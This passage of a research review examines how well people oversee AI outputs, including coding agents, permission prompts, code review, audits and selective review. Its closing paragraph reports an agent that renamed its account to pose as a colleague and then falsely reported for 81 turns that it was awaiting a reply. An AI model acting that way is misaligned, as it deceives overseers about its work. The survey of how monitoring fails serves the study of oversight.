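Dell'Acqua's theory resembles the rule that a check is worth making when its expected benefit outweighs the effort. In his model, a person who makes the effort is always right. Suppose that a recruiter dislikes the effort a tenth as much as she values a correct decision. She will check an AI that is wrong 15 per cent of the time, and their joint accuracy will be 100 per cent. If the AI's error rate drops to 5 per cent, she will stop checking, and their joint accuracy will fall to 95 per cent.

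Without AI, the recruiters in the experiment made the correct decision 72 per cent of the time, so those with the 85 per cent accurate AI would have gained about 11 points by accepting everything it recommended. Collins (2024) therefore argued in a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Results from the group with near-perfect AI support his argument. Those recruiters had read that its recommendations were correct in more than 99 per cent of cases, yet they overrode about 15 per cent of them, and nearly every override was a mistake. As in the face-matching experiments, underusing accurate advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did.

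Popular accounts of the experiment have gone beyond its results. Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, although the difference was not significant. But Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. The paper's abstract says that recruiters with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was about three points in both halves of the task.

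Collins also pointed out that the instructions gave the two imperfect AIs different descriptions as well as different percentages. They described the better one as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording could have caused the difference in effort. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. Collins wanted a replication that varied the words and the numbers separately. He expected it to reproduce the effect on time but not the effect on accuracy.

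No such replication seems to have appeared. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, still presented the experiment in 2026 as part of its foundational research. The experiment remains unusual because it randomly assigned different levels of AI accuracy to professionals doing their normal kind of work. But results from an hour with an AI that is wrong on 15 or 25 per cent of cases are weak evidence of how people would monitor one that is wrong on 1 per cent over several months.

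### Programmers checking an agent's code

AI agents carry out a task themselves, for example by writing and running a program, and leave a person to accept the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such work. They did this in a laboratory rather than in the field, and they chose when the agent would be wrong.

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. Its code for another failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. Its code for the remaining task had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

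Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over code with the defect still in it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
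| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly. The largest drop was from cases where participants checked the work in some general way to cases where they used a check suited to the task. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its work, would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant. Similarly, some of Manzey's engineering students opened the right readings and still followed the wrong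 diagnosis.

Participants checked the code in more than nine tasks in ten, but the time they spent was a better guide to whether they fixed the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though fixing a defect itself takes time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

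The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so high reliability cannot explain these misses. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### How long a visible failure kept people alert

Overall, a visible failure did not make people more careful with the next task, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to. Participants fixed about 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 per cent of those that came after it.

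Dissanayake and colleagues found a different result when they looked more closely at the order of the tasks. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came between the two. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly restores people's scrutiny and that a single success can undo the benefit.

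This is weak evidence for such a fast decline. Only six people had a correct task in between, and each contributed up to two of the 11 results. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 8 per cent of the silent defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. The difference remained significant after adjustment for difficulty. But if alertness had simply worn off, people should have returned to the 39 per cent they managed before any visible failure. They managed only 9 per cent, which suggests that chance exaggerated the drop.

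Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that the effect lasted much longer. Their participants were still checking more thoroughly 20 diagnoses after an early failure. These participants had either accepted the wrong advice or worked out for themselves that it was wrong, whereas the programmers learned what to fix from a failed check and a comment. People may learn less from an error when software finds it for them.

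Showing people their own results seems to have helped more. After the first round, participants learned how their first three programs had done, and they then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were better at recognising defects in the second round, though they did not check more often. Practice could account for some of the improvement, since everyone saw their results, which left no comparison group.

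### Approving commands from a coding agent

Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, which in manual mode asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The true share of harmful or mistaken commands is unknown. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most requests with a classifier that blocks commands it labels dangerous, so the company had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

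Anthropic suspects that many people approve Claude Code's requests by reflex, and notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The comparison shows that users are willing to say no. But a careful person might well reject many plans and few commands, because a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wants, while most commands are routine steps in work the user has already requested.

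The 97 per cent figure covers only the requests that users still saw, and they had turned off many others. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic tested the explanation more directly with a planted error. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

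The testers were not protecting their own code, and might have read more carefully if they had been. Even so, 13.6 per cent is a very low catch rate for an error that needed no expertise to interpret. The rate also fell during the session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but so could differences between testers, because those who approve requests without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner. Separating these explanations would require planting the command at random times and accounting for each tester's pace.

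Anthropic's counts suggest that these testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers rejected six of them. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. This measure ignores false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

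A high approval rate can mean that the AI is nearly always right, that people check it badly, or both. Let e be the share of requests that a user ought to reject, k her catch rate, and f the share of acceptable requests that she rejects anyway. The approval rate is then

1 − e × k − (1 − e) × f.

The record gives one number, and the formula has three unknowns. The table shows invented users who each reject 30 requests in 1,000.

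| | Requests she should reject | Of these, she rejects | Of these, she approves | Acceptable requests she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful user | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor agent, careless user | 200 | 30 | 170 | 0 |
| Good agent, careless user | 10 | 1 | 9 | 29 |

All three have the same approval rate, but the careful user approves nothing harmful, while the careless user with the poor agent approves 170 requests she should have stopped.

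Even with a separate estimate of the catch rate, the rejection rate gives only an upper limit on the share of requests that were bad. If real users caught 13.6 per cent of bad requests, as the testers did, a rejection rate of 3 per cent would mean that at most 22 per cent of requests were bad. The true figure could be almost zero, because people also reject requests after changing their minds or deciding to do the step themselves.

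A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. If it rises from 95 to 97 per cent over a year, the agent may have improved, its users may have become less careful, or the users who rejected requests most often may have left.

### Interrupting an agent, and experience

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Here too the agent's error rate is unknown. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stopping.)

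Users approved more of the agent's actions as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it nearly twice as often, which complacency alone would not explain. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent actively but supervise it differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. They still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

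A user who interrupts more often is not necessarily monitoring more closely. If she approves each command, she can stop a mistake by refusing permission. Once she lets commands run without approval, she can stop a mistake only by interrupting, so she would interrupt more often even if she noticed fewer mistakes than before.

Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of them. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and users already had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent.

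The figures also do not track the same people from novice to expert. The data covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been unusually ready to delegate from the start. A better analysis would compare only these users' early sessions with their later ones.

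In Anthropic's data on its own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions less worrying, but an average does not show whether the staff caught a smaller share of the remaining failures.

### Code review when AI writes most of the code

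Software companies usually require a second person to review a proposed change before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers did not control the AI's accuracy and could not measure the true rate of defects.

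By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-authored. Human review became both less common and thinner.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. Based on the shares in the table, for every 100 changes a team handled before, 11 had no human review and 39 received a written comment. The same team would now handle 310 changes, of which about 99 would have no human review and 65 would receive a comment. People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but on a much smaller share of them.

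This seems to fit the attention theory better than the idea that reliable AI makes people less vigilant. Each reviewer had twice as many changes and could not give all of them the same care. Reviewers evidently did not scrutinise a change less because AI had written it. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review. After the company set its target, AI-authored changes also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to acceptance.

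An approval without a comment is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the whole change and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues call these approvals silent and treat commented reviews as the substantive ones. This is reasonable for measuring a trend but not for judging a single review.

Obvious signs of trouble did not increase. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Someone has to notice a defect before undoing the change that caused it, so a company that looks at its code less may also find fewer defects. The study also looked for bug fixes only within one or two weeks, and some defects take longer to appear.

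Open-source projects give similarly mixed evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI software, again without data on how often the code was wrong. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it seems to reflect who submits AI changes rather than how reviewers treat AI code in general.

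The contributors whom that study calls "fleet operators" had a much lower review rate, which fell below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI may have widened an existing gap in supervision.

A review recorded as human may also include a good deal of AI judgement. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, found that 79 per cent of developers had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review of it. A quarter had used it to decide which parts of a change to look at. Most said they checked whether AI comments on a change were valid. But if the AI guiding a reviewer misses the same kinds of error as the AI that wrote the code, the reviewer will tend to look in the wrong places, and the record will still show a human review.

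### Drivers, and records without an error count

Driving records are just as hard to interpret. Uber checked video of its operators too infrequently to know how common phone use was among them, and Ford's eye-tracking software classed the San Antonio driver as attentive just before he crashed.

Cameras that record the same drivers over months could show whether they look away from the road more as they get used to a system that steers for them. But an increase would not show that the system's reliability caused it, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. A driver who comes to use it mainly on empty motorways will look away more often partly because there is less to see. A fair comparison needs footage of the same driver on similar roads with the automation off.

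Software updates create another difficulty, because the machine may improve while its user gains experience. He et al. had this problem when they tried to separate the effect of new AI models on developers' output from the effect of growing use. As a test, they added a fictitious model release in a month without a real one, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. Researchers studying attention could as easily attribute to experience a change that better software caused, or the reverse.

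Supervision records that don't count errors can show how much people checked and whether that changed, but not what share of errors they caught or what error rate remained after checking. Without those two rates, nobody can tell whether checking less was a sensible response to better AI or a dangerous one.

Apart from planting errors, the most direct way to find the missing numbers is to audit a sample of the outputs people approved. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 AI outputs and rejects 30, of which 10 were wrong. An auditor rechecks 200 of the 970 she approved and finds two errors, which suggests about ten in all 970. The AI was therefore wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and the reviewer caught roughly half of its errors. But two errors are so few that her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 90 per cent. The more accurate the AI and its reviewer are, the more outputs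 the auditor has to recheck to narrow that range.

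## Arguments about human checking of very accurate AI

An audit can estimate how often an AI is wrong and what share of its errors people catch. These two figures give the residual error rate:

residual error rate = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate).

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found catch rates of 82 per cent for variable automation and 33 per cent for constant automation. Suppose an AI gets 12 per cent of its outputs wrong and its checker catches 82 per cent of the errors. About 2.2 per cent of the outputs then stay wrong. If a better AI gets 1 per cent wrong and the checker catches only 33 per cent of the errors, 0.67 per cent stay wrong. The lower catch rate would undo only part of the improvement in the AI.

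A better AI can still make the combined result worse if the checker was very good to begin with. Let k₁ be her catch rate before the AI improves and k₂ her catch rate afterwards. If the AI's errors fall tenfold, the residual error rate rises only if

(1 − k₂) ÷ 10 > 1 − k₁.

The left side is at most one tenth, even if she stops checking altogether, so k₁ must have been above 90 per cent. People can catch that many errors when the errors are easy to see and the checker has no other task, as with the participants in the 1993 experiment who only watched the gauges. A checker who used to catch 95 per cent of errors would have to keep catching at least half.

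If an AI makes half as many errors but the person reviewing its work checks less, the rate of uncaught errors can still rise if the reviewer used to catch more than 50 per cent of them. This threshold is lower for smaller improvements. An employer should therefore worry more when people stop checking a slightly better AI than when they stop checking a much better one.

The formula counts all errors as equally harmful. In the first example, the number of uncorrected errors falls by a factor of about 3.2, so total harm would rise if the average uncorrected error became more than about 3.2 times as harmful. This could happen if developers fixed common, minor mistakes and left rare, serious ones. The formula also leaves out harmful overrides. At an error rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 33 per cent, a checker who spoils one correct output in 300 cancels the benefit of her checking.

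### Safeguards that fail together

The formula needs the rate at which people catch the errors that the AI actually makes, which may differ from the rate at which they catch problems in general. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies the AI's miss rate by people's general miss rate to argue that an imperfect AI can still make laboratories safer. Radpour calculates that if a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI spots 70 per cent, the proportion missed by both is 20% × 30% = 6%. Radpour recognises that people who defer to an AI will share its errors, but expects an AI that only advises to make errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention.

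Multiplying is correct only if the hazards that the AI misses are no harder than average for the person. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that helps radiologists look for breast cancer. They add a term to the calculation:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be difficult for both. In the table's invented example, which uses Radpour's averages, half of the hazards are easy and half are hard.

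| Hazards | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hard half | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| All | 20% | 30% | 9% |

Both safeguards fail in 9 per cent of cases instead of 6, although the person never sees the AI's answer. For cases where she sees it, Strigini and colleagues consider separately how often she fails when the machine is right and when it is wrong. Suppose these rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and the machine is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. She then fails in 16 per cent of cases overall. Halving the machine's errors would reduce this to 13 per cent if her two rates stayed the same. But if she relies on the better machine so heavily that she fails in 70 per cent of the cases it gets wrong, the overall rate is 16 per cent again.

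Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before adopting a language model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians misdiagnose the same cases. Clinicians and the model would diagnose a set of cases separately, and the hospital would score both against a reference standard. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8 per cent, only the model in 6 per cent and both in 1.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent.

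Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence. Under this limit, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. They know of no published comparison of this kind on a hospital's own cases.

An employer who plants errors can make a simpler comparison. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) divides the share of an AI's own errors that a checker misses by the share she misses of errors from other sources. If she misses 40 per cent of the AI's errors and 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and her result on the planted errors overstates how well she catches the AI's.

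### Reviewing every output

The best argument for reviewing every output is that even a poor checker stops some errors. In a million outputs with an error rate of 1 per cent, someone who catches a third of the errors stops about 3,300. If a single error could kill someone, stopping that many may justify a great deal of labour. A person may also know things that the AI doesn't. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared doctors with language models on the same written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual doctors listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

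Besides finding inaccurate outputs, people can spot malicious manipulation and judge whether a decision is fair (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but oversight need not mean approving each output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: approving each decision, watching for exceptions, and setting objectives and reviewing overall performance.

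Having people review every AI output can give false assurance. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. In a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, doctors who received wrong advice from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the record of an agent's steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

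Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and that disagreements go to a second clinician. This keeps the two judgements independent but saves no clinician time, so the reason to use AI would be better diagnoses rather than lower costs. An employer that relies on reviewers also needs to know how well they perform. *READY or Not* (2026), which describes a way to assess AI agents before deployment, treats the reviewers' success rate as a quantity to measure or state as an assumption.

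### Removing the checker

Some argue that a firm might do better without human checkers once an AI is clearly better than they are. In their view, the most dangerous system works well enough for people to stop watching it but not well enough to run alone. People stay wary of a worse system, and their inattention matters little with a much better one. A firm could therefore split a decision into parts, fully automate those that a machine does far better than a person, and have people do the rest themselves instead of watching a machine. For instance, an insurer could let software accept simple claims but have staff decide every possible refusal, so that the software could never wrongly deny a payment.

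Security software provides some evidence that full automation can work. The US defence research agency DARPA barred human help in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. According to Ghanem, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. Some defensive actions also have to happen faster than a person could approve them.

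Participants in the laboratory experiments also monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constantly low, so the claim that people stay wary of a worse system is doubtful. A firm can't count on people to watch a mediocre AI closely.

Even a very accurate AI can make many errors if it makes enough decisions. One that errs once in 10,000 decisions makes 1,000 errors in ten million, and performing better than a person on average does not show how serious those errors are. The firm must also compare the AI with a person again whenever the AI or its work changes. Ghanem argues that even when an AI is very accurate, people must decide what it ought to do, answer for it and be able to stop it. They can do all of this without approving individual actions.

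### Sending only some cases to people

In selective review, people focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong, usually those the AI is least confident about. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how errors cluster in software that judges a text's sentiment towards a person or thing mentioned in it. The last two columns follow from the reported error rates.

| Text collection | Error rate overall | Error rate in the least confident 10% | Share of all errors in that 10% | Residual error rate with a perfect reviewer |
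|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBS | 13.2% | 42.2% | 32% | 9.0% |
| SL | 7.6% | 33.6% | 44% | 4.2% |

A reviewer who finds an error in every third output has little reason to expect the next one to be correct. But even if she corrected every error she saw, more than half of all errors would remain.

Selecting which outputs people review helps less when the AI is very accurate. Reviewing a tenth of the outputs can raise the prevalence of errors among those reviewed at most tenfold, and only if every error falls in that tenth. If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would see at most one error per 100 outputs. People in the search experiments still missed many targets at that prevalence.

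People can also miss an AI's errors when errors are common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Rarity cannot explain this result, since most of the AI's answers were wrong, but the questions may have been hard for people too.

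Confident errors are a more basic problem because selective review does not catch them. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that look for invented statements in AI-written text. For GPT-6 Luna and especially GPT-6 Sol, more errors fell in the highest band of confidence than in any other. But for a model called clef, only 10 per cent of errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so selective review might work well with one model and badly with another.

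*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked AI systems to rate their own confidence. The systems were less accurate on cases involving modern statutes, but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. The share of cases in which a system was wrong but rated its confidence at 9 or higher ranged from 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT to 31.7 per cent for Meta AI. A lawyer who reviewed only the answers rated below 9 would have missed all of these errors.

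*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more favourable to accepting confident judgements and escalating the rest. When the sample used to set the confidence threshold grew from 96 to 384 items, the median share of cases escalated fell from 32 to 13 per cent. But all the items came from one pool of benchmark questions, so a firm whose cases change over time would have to test the threshold again.

A firm can also select cases for review by how much an error would cost. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), a paper on spending a limited review budget, separates an answer's risk of being wrong from the value of reviewing it. The rule for when a check is worth its cost puts a £1 million payment with a 0.1 per cent chance of error ahead of a £100 payment with a 20 per cent chance.

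The method depends less on the AI if staff also review some cases it did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for a US food-assistance programme. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when the AI flagged every error it could detect and staff reviewed only the flagged cases. 25 reached it when the AI flagged only 60 per cent of those errors but staff also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. The simulation assumed that staff corrected 80 per cent of the errors the AI flagged, but they might correct fewer if most of their work became checking flags.

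### Audits and automatic checks

People could audit a sample of outputs afterwards instead of watching every one, and leave immediate checks to software. An auditor can spend an hour on a case that a reviewer with a long queue would approve in seconds. For immediate checks, Ghanem prefers programs that apply fixed rules, such as tests of whether code handles memory safely. These programs don't learn from the same data as the AI that wrote the code, so they shouldn't share its blind spots. But they find only the kinds of fault their designers anticipated.

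A second AI can help by looking for more kinds of fault, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, so it helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the errors of different models become more similar as the models become more capable. Ghanem describes an experiment in which taking the majority answer from three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five programs produced less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent.

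An AI checker may also stop checking when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI drafts that each contained nine financial figures. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every figure was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. In almost every review the model checked either all the figures or none, and it switched between the two close to that rate. This was sensible given the prompt, but a firm that tells such a checker that errors occur in 1 per cent of drafts may get no checking unless it makes the checks compulsory.

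Audits work poorly for very rare errors. If an auditor rechecks n random outputs and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that an AI errs less than once in 1,000 outputs, she needs to check about 3,000 outputs without finding an error, and to show that it errs less than once in a million, she needs to check about three million.

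An audit also comes too late to prevent the errors it finds. Ghanem would therefore let an AI act without approval only within limits that an accountable person has set, and only where the organisation can reverse the action in time. Any other action would require approval or be unavailable to the AI.

### Whether current AI is constant or variable

If steady reliability weakens monitoring, the uneven reliability of current AI might keep people alert. AI agents are less reliable on longer tasks, partly because errors accumulate. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable and nothing corrects an error, a 10-step task succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a 500-step task 61 per cent. Reliability also varies by subject, as the legal systems showed, and with details that shouldn't matter. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models' accuracy changed when the same clinical information was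 given in a different order.

An AI's reliability can change from one case to the next, whereas the variable automation in the laboratory became noticeably worse for ten minutes at a time. For someone who asks the AI only short, familiar questions, its reliability is in effect constant and high. Someone with more varied work encounters a range of error rates and may not know which one applies to a given case.

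Suppose nine in ten of an AI's tasks are short, and it gets 0.2 per cent of the short tasks and 10 per cent of the long ones wrong. Its average error rate is about 1.2 per cent. A person who reviews only the long tasks checks a tenth of the tasks but covers about 85 per cent of the errors. A person who doesn't know that length matters and reviews a random tenth would cover only about 10 per cent of them.

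A human checker's knowledge of where an agent tends to fail may soon be out of date. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling within months. A rule such as "check anything that would take a person more than an hour" could become too strict within a year, while the agent's weak subjects stay the same.

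Long tasks are also harder to check. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Typically, the first error that led to the failure came 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure appeared much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI annotated the runs. The sample contained only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents recover from their errors, but they suggest that a person with limited time should examine an agent's early decisions as well as its final answer.

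In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only the latest message would have seen no sign that the agent had asked the wrong person.
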